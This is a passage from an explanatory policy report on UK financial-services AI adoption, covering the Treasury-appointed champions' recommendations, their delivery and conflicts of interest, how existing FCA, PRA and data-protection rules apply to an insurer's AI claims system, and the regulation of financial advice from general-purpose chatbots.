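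Where responsibility for a recommendation is shared, the government's acceptance covers only its own part. For example, the champions want the FCA to review how chatbots affect consumers and competition, and the Treasury to use the findings when it considers where the regulatory perimeter should lie. The Treasury can agree to its part immediately, but it will have no findings to use until the FCA, which makes its own decisions, has completed the review.

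Nobody can accept a recommendation on behalf of the whole industry, so each firm has to decide for itself. The trade body techUK welcomed the assurance scheme with some enthusiasm, but its members can still decide not to pay for it. A shared scheme is also worth little to the first few firms that join.

Accepting a recommendation can also commit the government to very little. Recommendation 9 calls for "pragmatic adjustments" to the visa system and lists some that ministers could make. By accepting it, ministers agreed to change something about visas but did not say what or when.

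### Following a recommendation to delivery

"Accepted" and "delivered" are easy to confuse in announcements, so it helps to track each recommendation through five delivery stages:

- Recommended: the champions have asked for it.
- Accepted: the body with the power to act has agreed.
- Begun: that body has taken a practical step, such as opening a consultation or starting a review.
- Completed: it has done what the champions asked.
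- Shown to have had an effect: there is evidence of a difference to firms, their customers or the financial system.

On 10 July the government designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together with Oracle, as critical third parties, according to techUK. The champions published Recommendation 4, on critical suppliers, four days later. It still described large AI and cloud providers as outside direct regulatory oversight, presumably because the champions had finished writing before the announcement.

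The work had therefore begun before the champions formally asked for it. The Treasury accepted its part on 14 July, and by late November the regulators had started overseeing the designated companies, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

Whether the recommendation is complete depends on how broadly one reads it. The champions asked the authorities to assess critical AI providers as well as cloud providers, and to designate them "where appropriate". The companies designated in July are cloud suppliers, though some also make AI models. techUK thought the wording might eventually cover the developers of the most advanced models, though it did not directly imply this. "Begun" seems the fairest label for December 2026, with a good part of the work done.

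Evidence that supervision has an effect would have to come from events, such as regulators finding a weakness at one of the four companies and getting it fixed, or banks recovering faster from an outage than before. A few months of supervision are not enough to show either.

A recommendation can reach the last stage with little help from the champions. In this example, MPs had called for designations in January, and techUK had pressed for progress shortly before the government acted. A judgement of the champions' work therefore has to consider separately whether they made a difference.

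### Ministers, the end date and the reappointment

HM Treasury's list of office-holders shows that four people have served as Economic Secretary since Labour came to power in 2024: Tulip Siddiq, Emma Reynolds, Rigby and Blake. Rigby, the champions' original minister, first took the post on 6 September 2025 and held it for about eight months. Blake, the MP for Cities of London and Westminster, then served for just under ten weeks before Rigby returned.

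The change of Chancellor was potentially more serious, because a new Chancellor could have quietly dropped the plan. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) confirms that John Healey replaced Reeves on 20 July, six days after the government accepted the plan. The government website now marks it as a publication of the previous government, led by Keir Starmer. On 22 July techUK, which wanted the work to go ahead, said it expected it to continue, noting that the recommendations were independent and that the industry and regulators had helped develop them.

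The appointments were due to end on 30 September. The terms allowed for an extension but stated that none should be presumed. The first public announcement seems to have come on 25 November, when Rigby told a techUK summit that the two would continue, as Business Quarter reported. The summit was about AI sovereignty, meaning how much control a country or company has over the AI it depends on.

That leaves eight weeks in which the champions' status is unclear. The Chancellor may have extended the appointments without announcing it, or they may have lapsed while everyone carried on as before. On 15 October, Koopman (2026), in *Starling warns UK risks being 'second in the queue' on AI*, still described Rees as the Treasury's AI champion, but a newspaper's description does not settle the question. The uncertainty has some practical importance because the terms of reference, including the rules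 on conflicts of interest, apply to the appointment. If the appointments had lapsed by October, it is not obvious which rules applied.

The trade press is the best available evidence of what the champions are now meant to do, because any Treasury notice of the reappointment and any revised terms are hard to find. Telecompaper reports that they will keep advising the government and continue "delivery" of their plan. Business Quarter describes them as coordinating the industry's implementation of it.

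In January, their job was to advise the minister. They now have to coordinate delivery, which means persuading the FCA to start a review, persuading rival banks to share embarrassing mistakes, and chasing the Home Office about visas. Neither report mentions new powers or staff for this. The government announced the reappointments alongside a £700 million package for AI security, resilience, public trust and British technology, but Business Quarter gives no indication that the champions will control any of the money.

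The reappointment is still the best evidence so far that the Burnham government supports the plan. Under the original terms, reappointment needed the Chancellor's agreement, and ministers could easily have let the posts expire.

### Objections to the choice of champions

Two unpaid champions with full-time jobs are a small team for such a large industry, although the Treasury originally promised only one and its officials support them. The role depends more on bringing people together than on knowing every part of finance, but the plan barely covers insurance and capital markets, which suggests that a third or fourth champion from those areas would have been useful.

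Both champions come from banks. Starling is young and Lloyds has many older systems, so between them Rees and Dhawan know a good range of the problems banks face. Rigby defended the appointments in January by citing their "deep, real-world experience of deploying AI safely at scale", according to HM Treasury. That is a reasonable argument for choosing practitioners over, say, academics or consultants, but a weaker one for choosing two from the same part of the industry when the terms of reference gave priority to other parts.

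Neither champion works for an AI company. Someone who builds models might have better understood what suppliers can disclose about them and what a certificate could guarantee. But they would have had a conflict of interest at least as awkward as a banker's, since under the plan the authorities would look harder at AI companies' products. AI suppliers could also make their case through techUK, and a separate government champion covers digital technologies. The lack of a consumer representative is harder to defend, because the plan deals with financial advice and payments, where customers can lose money.

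In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed the use of outside industry expertise through these appointments. In reply, Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, cited the government's ambition for a technologically advanced financial sector and the champions' role in achieving it (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services*, 2026).

The most serious objection is that the champions' employers have a stake in the advice. The two must declare conflicts, withdraw from some discussions, and follow any other measures set by the Treasury's most senior official, who can get help from the government's Propriety and Ethics Team if necessary.

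These rules suit narrow conflicts best. If the Treasury were choosing between two software suppliers and Dhawan owned shares in one, he would leave the room. But the champions normally discuss the rules for financial firms, and nearly any change to those rules could affect the profits of Lloyds and Starling. The terms do not define "financial interest". A very strict definition would prevent either champion from discussing much of the plan, so the Treasury must mean something narrower. For non-financial interests, the terms restrict only taking part "as Chair". This wording looks copied from the rules for a committee, since the terms do not give either champion anything to chair.

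Rees's interview with Koopman shows how the two roles can overlap. Rees argued that Britain needed far more investment in its own AI infrastructure and that the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund was "really not a lot of money". The interview accompanied Starling's announcement that it would train a model on computers owned by Civo, a British cloud company. Her argument may well be right, and many firms besides Starling would benefit from more computing capacity in Britain. She did not ask for money for Starling or Civo. But a minister reading the article would have struggled to tell whether she was speaking as the government's champion or as a bank executive launching a product.

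Asking who would gain from each recommendation and who would pay for it is a better test than looking at the champions' job titles. The table gives a rough answer, based on the champions' proposals and assuming that somebody carries them out.

| Recommendation | Who stands to gain | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearer expectations | Firms, especially small ones | Regulators, and the firms whose fees fund them |
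| 2. Chatbot review | Customers, if better safeguards follow; banks that compete with chatbots | The FCA, and AI companies if new rules follow |
| 3. Standard wording | Customers and regulated firms | Firms that adopt it |
| 4. Supplier oversight | Banks, insurers and their customers | Designated suppliers and the regulators |
| 5. Incident sharing | Firms that learn from others' mistakes | Firms that report their own |
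| 6. Assurance scheme | Firms that buy AI, and suppliers that pass | Suppliers or firms, depending on who pays for the audits |
| 7. Skills Compact | Employees and employers | Firms that sign |
| 8. Skills plan | Employees and employers | Firms and perhaps taxpayers |
| 9. Easier visas | Employers, foreign specialists and their families | The Home Office, through administration and any cut in fees |
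| 10. Agentic payments | Payment firms, retailers and customers | Whoever has to refund a customer when an agent makes a mistake |

Financial firms gain from all ten in some way, but this proves little because the Treasury appointed the champions to help those firms. Any case where large banks would gain at someone else's expense would be more revealing.

Most of the recommendations do not fit that description. Lloyds can pay lawyers to work out how five sets of rules apply to a new system, but a broker with 30 employees cannot, so a free guide from the regulators would help the broker more and remove a small advantage that Lloyds has now. The assurance scheme would also help small firms more, because examining a supplier's model costs a small customer about the same as a large one. A bank with hundreds of AI systems would probably have more incidents to report to a register than a firm with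 two.

The chatbot review is the clearest case where the interests of banks and AI companies could conflict. In the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, Rees and Dhawan complain of an "asymmetry" between regulated firms, which face strict obligations, and AI companies that can give similar help without those obligations. They want a "level playing field". Starling has its own AI financial assistant, so it would benefit from stricter rules for competing chatbots or looser rules for banks.

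However, there are good reasons not to dismiss the recommendation as lobbying. The champions deliberately left open what any new rules should contain, and they asked the FCA, which is not a competitor, to gather the evidence. The Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive with no bank's profits to protect, also called for a three-to-six-month review of the perimeter to protect people who take financial advice from unregulated chatbots.

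Agentic payments raise a less obvious conflict of interest. The champions want clear rules on who is liable when an AI agent makes a payment the customer did not want, but they do not propose any. Both of their employers run current accounts and could face large bills under some possible rules. The champions suggest that industry should lead the first stage of writing standards, perhaps with a neutral body bringing the parties together. If banks and payment companies dominate that stage, they may settle the most expensive questions before customers and retailers have a say. The neutral body could reduce this risk by including consumer groups from the start.

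The possible influence of the champions' employers is harder to see in what the plan leaves out. Every new task for financial firms is voluntary. The plan proposes neither compulsory reporting of near misses nor the AI market stress tests that MPs wanted, and it calls for regulators to confirm that they will keep their present approach. Lloyds and Starling would presumably welcome all of this, but so would many other firms that the champions consulted. The Treasury had also asked for faster adoption, so the plan alone cannot show whose preferences it reflects.

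In January the Treasury said it had followed the established processes for declaring and managing interests, but its announcement did not include Rees's and Dhawan's declarations. If it published them and listed any discussions from which either had withdrawn, outsiders could check how the rules had worked while the two were writing the plan.

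## Applying existing financial rules to AI

Recommendation 1 is for the regulators to keep Britain's general rules and make them easier to find and follow. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that firms told the champions they liked the current approach and did not want a new regime for AI. They complained that they had to piece guidance together from many sources, that the testing schemes had few places, and that smaller firms and new entrants found it hardest to get help. Firms also wanted the regulators to explain what broad principles mean for an AI system, particularly on the Consumer Duty, model risk management, explainability and accountability.

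Rees and Dhawan responded by suggesting that the regulators consider confirming that the present approach will stay, working together where their requirements overlap, holding workshops on points of uncertainty, and setting up a support hub. They allowed for exceptions because AI "may raise novel questions that may warrant a targeted response". So they oppose a rulebook for AI but would accept a new rule on a particular problem.

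### The argument over AI-specific rules

The FCA's main argument is that AI changes too quickly for new rules to keep up. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that it would not write rules for AI because the technology changes "every three to six months", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. New rules take far longer than that. The FCA first consulted on the Consumer Duty in May 2021 and brought it into force in July 2023, enough time for AI to change at least four times at the rate Rathi described.

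General rules also treat similar cases the same way. Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim loses money whether the mistake came from an AI model, an old statistical formula or an employee. A rule for AI alone would need a definition of AI, and firms would have a reason to design systems that fell just outside it.

Many financial firms agree with the FCA, partly because they fear duplication. After the Treasury Committee's report, the law firm Linklaters argued that new standards would overlap with the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, which already come with extensive guidance. It added that firms would in practice have to treat any new guidelines on AI as rules.

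Some respondents to the FCA asked for defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice because they worried about errors and invented information. The FCA replied that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime could already handle the risks, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025). The two regimes do make a firm and a named executive responsible when AI advice goes wrong, but they do not specify how often it can go wrong before the FCA objects.

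Rules about outcomes also tend to expose failures only after customers have suffered them, whereas a specific rule could require a particular test before launch. The FCA could answer that the Consumer Duty already obliges firms to avoid foreseeable harm, so a firm that launches an untested system is in breach from the first day. But few firms would skip testing altogether, and it is harder to apply the duty to a firm that did some testing and finds out only after launch whether it was enough.

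Uncertainty can also slow adoption. In September the consultant Venkatramana (2026) warned in *Don't hold your breath for an FCA rulebook on AI* that British insurers were waiting for a rulebook that would never come.

The MPs asked for guidance, not an AI rulebook, and the champions also want practical explanations, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about how specific the guidance should be, and the industry is divided on this too. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, by TheCityUK, a trade body for financial and professional services, reports that some members saw value in non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

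Supervisors form opinions about firms' AI systems whether or not they publish those opinions. A large bank hears them at regular meetings, while a small broker may hear them only after something has gone wrong. Published examples therefore seem the better choice, although the worry that guidance will turn into rules is reasonable, and the FCA would need to be clear about the examples' legal status.

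### How the rules apply to one insurer

Suppose a mid-sized insurer sells home and travel cover and receives 40,000 claims a year. It wants to buy an AI system that reads each claim, the customer's photographs and the policy, and recommends that a claims handler pay, refuse or investigate. No regulator has to approve the system before launch, but the insurer has to make sure it complies with the rules. It would probably work through them in roughly this order.

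| Rules | Main work before launch | Who signs off in the firm | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Assess the risks to claimants and decide what part people will play in decisions | The executive who owns the project, with advice from the data protection officer | Information Commissioner's Office |
| Consumer Duty | Test results for different groups of customers and write clear explanations of refusals | The head of claims, who answers to the board | FCA |
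| Model risk management | Have someone independent test the model and record its limits | Usually the chief risk officer, by the firm's own choice | PRA, through its general rules on governance |
| Senior managers regime | Write down who is accountable for the system and its results | The chief executive and the board | FCA and PRA |

The regulators expect firms to build on their existing data protection practices. McGachie and Neil (2025), lawyers at DLA Piper, advise firms to apply familiar principles such as fairness, transparency, accuracy and accountability to each use of AI. An insurer must also write a formal assessment of the risks to people if a system affects whether they get paid.

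The firm then has to decide whether a person or the system is really making the decision. When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, that person has a right to know, to object and to have a human review it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made such decisions easier for firms to justify, but kept tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive information, such as the medical records often included in travel claims.

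Keeping a handler in charge may not let the insurer avoid the issue. If each handler gets through 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day, they have 84 seconds for each claim and may simply click "agree". The law requires meaningful human involvement but sets no minimum time, so the insurer has to judge whether 84 seconds is enough. It would have a better argument if handlers could see the evidence and sometimes overruled the system.

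Under the **Consumer Duty**, the insurer must look beyond average accuracy. Suppose its staff wrongly refuse 1.5% of claims, at the same rate for everyone. They make 600 such mistakes a year, including 30 among the 2,000 claimants the firm has identified as vulnerable, for example because they are seriously ill. In trials, the AI system makes 400 such mistakes, but 120 of them affect vulnerable claimants, perhaps because their paperwork is less complete.

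| Who decides | Wrong refusals, vulnerable claimants | Wrong refusals, everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| AI system | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Staff for vulnerable claimants, AI system for the rest | 30 | 280 | 310 |

The AI system performs better overall but four times worse for vulnerable claimants. The Duty requires firms to monitor what happens to vulnerable customers, so the insurer could not defend the system by citing its overall result. Sending vulnerable claimants to staff gives the best result in the table, but it helps only those whose vulnerability the insurer knows about. The FCA has not set an acceptable error rate or a permitted gap between groups. If error rates differ by disability or another characteristic protected under equality law, the insurer could also face a discrimination claim.

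To check whether the system treats disabled people or ethnic minorities worse, the insurer needs to know which claimants belong to those groups. It may not have that information, and data protection law restricts how insurers can collect and use it, so an answer from the FCA alone would not be enough.

The PRA's statement on model risk management, SS1/23, covers UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It would be a helpful guide at this stage, but it does not apply to insurers. The firms it covers must keep a list of their models, rank them by importance and have independent staff check them. These expectations apply to all of a firm's models, including an AI system that decides loan applications.

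The insurer still has to manage its risks under the PRA's general rules. It could voluntarily apply parts of SS1/23, but it can't be sure how much of the statement supervisors would expect it to follow.

**The senior managers regime.** According to the FCA, 84% of firms have someone accountable for their approach to AI, but that person is not necessarily accountable for a particular system's results. For example, the technology chief might buy a system, the chief risk officer check it and the head of claims use it. Unless the firm writes down who is responsible for what, each can blame the others.

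If the system breaks the rules, the regulators can take action against the senior manager responsible for that area, provided they can show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. As evidence of such steps, a head of claims could point to test results, monthly error reports, questions put to the supplier and a working off switch. It is unclear how well an executive must understand a bought-in model whose supplier will not explain it fully, and the MPs had asked for guidance on this point.

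After launch, the insurer has to keep measuring errors, because a new type of claim or an update from the supplier can change the system's behaviour. A customer who thinks a refusal was wrong can complain to the insurer and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes between customers and financial firms. The insurer would need to give reasons based on the claim and the policy, since a low score from the system is unlikely to persuade anyone.

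A lender that wanted to use AI to decide loan applications would face much the same rules, plus a duty to check that borrowers can afford the repayments. SS1/23 would apply to a large bank with approved internal models, but not to the many smaller banks that use standard formulas to calculate their capital requirements. It also wouldn't apply to a company that lends money without taking deposits, because the PRA doesn't supervise such companies.

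The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that material gaps and frictions remain for firms regulated by the FCA alone and for those also regulated by the PRA. The uncertainty grows as systems become more independent. If the insurer's software could settle and pay claims without a handler's approval, far more would depend on limits set in advance. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman said the Consumer Duty and senior managers regime would stay the same, but it expected clarification on how they apply to autonomous AI.

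### Getting help from regulators

The FCA offers most of its help through its AI Lab, which it launched in October 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) lists five initial parts. Firms can test systems in two of them, the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. The others are AI Spotlight, which showcases projects; the AI Sprint, which brought people together to discuss AI's future in finance; and the AI Input Zone, an online survey.

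The insurer could apply to the sandbox early on to compare a few models using the sandbox's data and computing power. Live Testing suits a later stage, when a regulated firm has a system almost ready for real customers and wants to work through the remaining problems with FCA staff.

A firm would have to apply for Live Testing while applications were open. In a 2025 feedback statement, the FCA said it had opened applications for the first group on 9 July and extended the deadline to 15 September, with work due to begin in October. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, and might take more depending on the range of uses and how well the applicants represented the industry. Braidwood (2026), in a guide for the company Glacis, reported that the second group had eight firms.

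The original plan therefore offered roughly 20 places at most, in an industry with tens of thousands of regulated firms. Figures for applicants are harder to find, so an insurer can't easily estimate its chances of getting a place. The FCA says it has helped more than 200 firms across all its AI testing and machine learning services, which would be about 1% of the firms it regulates even if there were only 20,000.

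The FCA could never work closely with every firm, so the schemes should not be judged only by their number of places. A few well-chosen tests might teach the rest of the industry a good deal. The FCA's proposal for Live Testing drew 67 responses from banks, insurers, AI specialists, academics and others, and Freshfields described the feedback as strongly supportive. But outsiders will benefit only if they learn what happened in the tests. The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of a process lasting about 12 months. If that period began in October 2025, the report is due in autumn 2026, though the second group's work could delay it into 2027.

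Which?, the consumer group, supports the FCA's sandboxes on the condition that the FCA also uses them to search actively for blind spots in regulation. This condition seems right, because if several firms in a test cannot explain to customers why they were refused, the FCA learns something about its rules as well as about those firms. An evaluation that reported only successful products would leave this out.

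The insurer would take questions about personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which publishes guidance on AI, answers questions from innovators and runs its own sandbox. The champions also cite the ICO's work with industry on AI agents. The ICO and the FCA both belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, so a question that concerns both would naturally go there. The PRA is not a member, which is a serious gap for a bank or an insurer.

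### The proposed support hub

The champions suggest a Financial Services AI Adoption Support Hub. It would have an information portal listing resources such as news from the AI Lab and the Information Commissioner's reports on agents. It would also give firms access to supervisors and specialists, for example when a firm has an important and unusual use of AI. Freshfields thought a hub could reduce duplication between regulators and give firms a more coherent way to approach them, if the regulators implemented it well.

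A portal of links would be cheap and quick to build, and it would save the insurer some searching. But the insurer would still need a person, ideally one who can speak for more than one regulator, to say whether 84 seconds counts as meaningful human involvement.

Giving firms access to specialist staff costs more, though perhaps not a great deal. If 500 firms a year each needed 20 hours of specialist time, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Getting the regulators to agree on an answer may be harder than paying for the staff. They would also have to decide how far a firm can rely on the answer later, since they will not want to excuse a system that turns out to differ from its description.

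In April 2024 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began a one-year pilot of an AI and Digital Hub, where innovators could put a question to the forum's four members at once and receive informal advice. A new hub modelled on it could add the PRA, focus on finance and publish anonymised answers for other firms to use.

In describing the problem, the champions say the priority should be "a clear, authoritative single source of cross-regulator guidance", but in their recommendation they call this only something that "may be helpful to also consider". They do not say which regulator should run the hub or pay for it, and no regulator appears to have announced one by early December 2026.

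### What the FCA had published by December 2026

The largest piece of work was the FCA's publication on good and poor practice, which it had promised before the champions reported. In a June blog post, the FCA said the publication would cover questions such as how firms test models, monitor outcomes, treat vulnerable customers fairly and explain decisions made with AI. It collected examples through the Input Zone survey. Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, said the publication had to be "grounded in the latest" examples, according to FOW (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected it to become the FCA's practical benchmark for the industry.

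The FCA released *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* (2026) on 19 October, with examples from its supervision, its contacts with industry and the AI Lab. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins article published by LawFuel, advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reported that the FCA also cautioned firms about "overreliance" on these providers.

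More followed in November:

- On 19 November the FCA (2026) launched an online collection of real examples of AI adoption across financial services, to help firms spot trends and opportunities.
- On 24 November it published a page of expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The page is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It urged firms to put consumers first and communicate transparently, according to Simms (2026), in *FCA warns on danger of agentic AI blurring boundaries*.
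- By 30 November it had also outlined good and poor practice for agents and said they need clear limits to protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported.

The FCA did a respectable amount of work in six weeks and met the MPs' end-of-year deadline on the subjects they had named. It is more doubtful that it met their request in substance, because they wanted comprehensive guidance and its examples cover only the situations it chose to describe.

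Reactions to the October publication differed. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, welcomed it as a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". Bradley thought insurers would need different controls for different uses of AI, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the FCA's findings did little to clarify what it expects. The criticism is damaging because accountability was one of the publication's three subjects and one of the main things firms had asked about.

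Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported a warning from some lawyers that the FCA would step up supervision and enforcement after finding failings at more than 200 firms. Lawyers have an interest in such warnings, but it is plausible that a regulator will be less patient with bad practice once it has described it in public. The FCA should take care, since some of its examples came from firms that volunteered to test their systems with it. If firms believe that showing the FCA an unfinished system invites an investigation, fewer will volunteer.

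The parts of recommendation 1 are at different stages. The FCA has completed the easiest by confirming that the general approach will stay, which was already its policy. Work on clearer information for firms has begun, mostly at the FCA. The November collection of examples does part of what the proposed portal would do, but it shows what other firms are doing rather than bringing together the requirements of the FCA, the PRA and the Information Commissioner. Access to specialists has not visibly changed since July. The October publication was already under way when the champions wrote their plan, so they can claim at most some of the credit for what followed.

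### What failure would look like

The recommendation could fail even if the regulators published a page every month, because the insurer's head of claims might still have the same questions. A useful example would describe a system, what the firm tested and how often it checked the results, and explain which rule the firm would have broken by doing less. Examples that only describe good firms as having "robust governance" and poor firms as lacking it would repeat the principles.

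The other test is whether small firms get access to support. The FCA could publish the number of applicants and places for each testing scheme by size of firm, along with the reasons for rejections. If most places keep going to firms with their own AI teams, the champions' complaint about access will still be valid. It would also still be valid if a hub opened but its specialists spent their time on large banks, which already know whom to contact.

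Later rounds of the Bank of England and FCA survey could show whether clearer guidance is working. Only around half of the firms that answered in full in 2026 reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. If the guidance works, that share should rise, and so should the number of small firms that use AI for something that matters to their customers. If AI use grows but monitoring does not, the champions will have achieved faster adoption without the safety they promised.

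## Financial advice from general-purpose chatbots

Clearer guidance from the FCA mainly helps the firms it regulates. Recommendations 2 and 3 deal with companies outside that group, whose general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about savings, pensions and debt. The champions want the FCA to review these answers, and the financial industry to agree on wording that shows customers which AI services are regulated.

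### What the law counts as advice

A company needs the FCA's permission to carry on activities inside the regulatory perimeter as a business, whether it is a bank, a technology firm or "even a dentist", as Mills put it in *The Mills Review* (2026). Advising people on investments is one of those activities, but the legal meaning of advice is narrower than the everyday one. A regulated firm can offer three kinds of help.

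| Kind of help | What the firm may do | What someone with £10,000 might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explain the options without recommending a particular investment to the customer | Shares have usually beaten cash over long periods, but they can fall sharply |
| Targeted support | Suggest something designed for a group of people in similar circumstances | People with spare cash and no expensive debts could consider this mixed fund |
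| Regulated advice | Recommend a particular investment as suitable for this customer, after checking their finances and aims | Put £6,000 in this fund and keep £4,000 in cash |

Targeted support is the newest of these and began in April 2026. The FCA's *AI for growth* describes a six-week exercise in which the regulator and firms tested draft rules for targeted support and a simplified form of advice. An executive at the investment company Fidelity expected targeted support to let providers offer "clearer nudges and guidance at key moments", according to Portfolio Adviser's *‘An essential guiding light for firms’*.

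The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Two apps could therefore use the same AI model and give the same answer, but only the one sold as a financial adviser would need authorisation.

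Not every lawyer accepts the FCA's conclusion. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argued that it deserves serious scrutiny, but conceded that there are "genuine legal complications". The wording of the law gives some support to this view. For most authorised firms, investment advice means a recommendation to a particular person, but for a company without authorisation it can also include an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment, whoever is asking. A chatbot that tells someone to buy a named fund comes close to this wider definition. One complication is whether a company that sells general software is advising on investments "by way of business", and Mills wants the FCA to examine how that test applies.

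### A saver with £10,000

Suppose a 35-year-old has £10,000 in a savings account, no debts, and no plans to spend the money for ten years. She asks her bank's AI assistant whether to invest it, and in what, then asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question.

The bank's answer depends on its permissions. If the bank offers only guidance, its assistant can explain how cash and shares differ but can't tell her which fund to buy. With permission for targeted support, the assistant can match her to a group, such as people who have plenty of cash for emergencies, and suggest a fund that suits the group. The bank would need permission to give full advice, and would have to check her circumstances, before the assistant could tell her that a fund suits her personally.

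The chatbot can ask the saver about her age, income and tolerance for risk, then propose a split between three named funds in a few seconds. Mills notes that such answers may draw on a person's own data and broader knowledge about them, whereas targeted support is designed for groups. The saver may well get her most personal answer from the chatbot company, even though it has the fewest obligations.

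Now suppose she puts the whole £10,000 into a single technology fund because of what she was told, and it falls by 40%.

| | Bank giving guidance only | Bank giving targeted support or advice | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it suggest a fund for her? | No | Yes, within its permission | The FCA does not currently prevent it |
| Who is liable for a bad answer? | The bank | The bank | Perhaps the AI company, under general law |
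| Can she go to the Financial Ombudsman? | Usually | Yes | No |
| Can she go to the compensation scheme? | Not for guidance alone | Yes, if the bank has failed and owes her compensation | No |

The Ombudsman would look at whether the bank had treated her fairly, for example whether a single technology fund was a reasonable suggestion for someone like her. It would not award her £4,000 just because the fund fell. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays when a regulated firm has collapsed and cannot meet its customers' claims, but it does not cover ordinary investment losses. The bank could not avoid responsibility by blaming an outside company that had built its assistant.

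To claim against the AI company, she would have to argue that it had broken a contract, a consumer protection law or some other legal duty, and that this had caused her loss. The company would probably have warned her in its terms not to rely on the chatbot's answers. Few people would go to court over £4,000 with such a doubtful case.

She would still have some protection after following the chatbot's advice. If she bought the fund through a regulated investment platform and the platform lost her order, she could complain about the platform. But the platform would not normally be responsible for the chatbot's choice of fund. Part of the public's confusion may arise because only some steps in a purchase like this are protected.

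### The advice gap and the surveys

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says that only around 9% of UK adults receive regulated advice, and attributes the figure to the FCA's 2025 survey of financial advice firms. A survey of firms can count clients but can't by itself show their share of the adult population, so the percentage presumably also relies on a population estimate or another survey.

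Cost is a large part of the explanation. An adviser who spent eight hours looking into the saver's circumstances at £150 an hour would charge £1,200, or 12% of her money. Few people would pay that, and most advisers would not want the work. Mills also reports that only 30% of consumers have life or income protection insurance and that £300 billion is held in accounts paying little interest.

The other figure the champions rely on, from research for the Mills Review, is that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. It presumably comes from an FCA-commissioned survey, described by EconoTimes, of 5,026 people who use retail financial services in April 2026. That survey found that 20% would use an AI tool able to act on its own, which matches one of the review's headline results.

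The 9% figure measures use of advisers and the 26% figure measures an attitude towards chatbots, so they don't show that almost three times as many people take advice from chatbots as from advisers. People may trust a chatbot without ever asking it about money, or ask it every week and check everything it produces.

The better evidence on use is an FCA survey from 24 July, but it covered only 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. If the sample was random, results for all 666 people have a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, and results for the less experienced investors have a wider one. The survey doesn't measure how many pensioners ask chatbots about their pensions.

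International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* gives more of the results. Forty-four per cent of the group wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% thought they would get compensation from the official scheme or the Ombudsman if it misled them. Thirty-eight per cent were happy to make an investment decision based only on AI, and 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 11% of the group knew that AI could be wrong and would still have relied on it alone.

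The April survey tested understanding differently, using a scenario in which a general-purpose tool gave advice on investment options. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route for recourse. Some of the other 60% may not have known the answer, rather than believing they were protected. Press reports have confused these results. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, gave 40% as the share of young investors who wrongly thought the FCA regulated chatbots, while other reports gave 44%.

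None of this shows whether the chatbots give good answers. In November 2025 the consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. The allowance for these tax-free accounts was £20,000, and ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. Developers have since replaced those models, so the test is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. A good new test would ask the same question many times with small changes, such as a hidden credit card debt, and check whether the answer changed when it should. It would also compare the answers with what people would do without a chatbot, which for most is to consult no adviser and leave their money where it is.

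### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Mills to study how advances in AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA took comments from 26 January to 24 February 2026 and published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) on 6 July. Mills had 140 written submissions, as well as the consumer survey and focus groups.

Mills expects people to hand over more of their financial decisions, and describes this as a spectrum of five human roles. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the third stage, AI acts as a consultant that compares options and recommends one, while the person decides. An approver authorises actions AI has prepared, and an observer watches while AI acts within agreed limits. The saver with £10,000 is at the consultant stage.

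Like the champions, he found the overall framework sound. He expects most of the rules to come under strain only at the last two stages, when AI prepares or takes actions. The perimeter is an exception because chatbots outside it already influence people's decisions.

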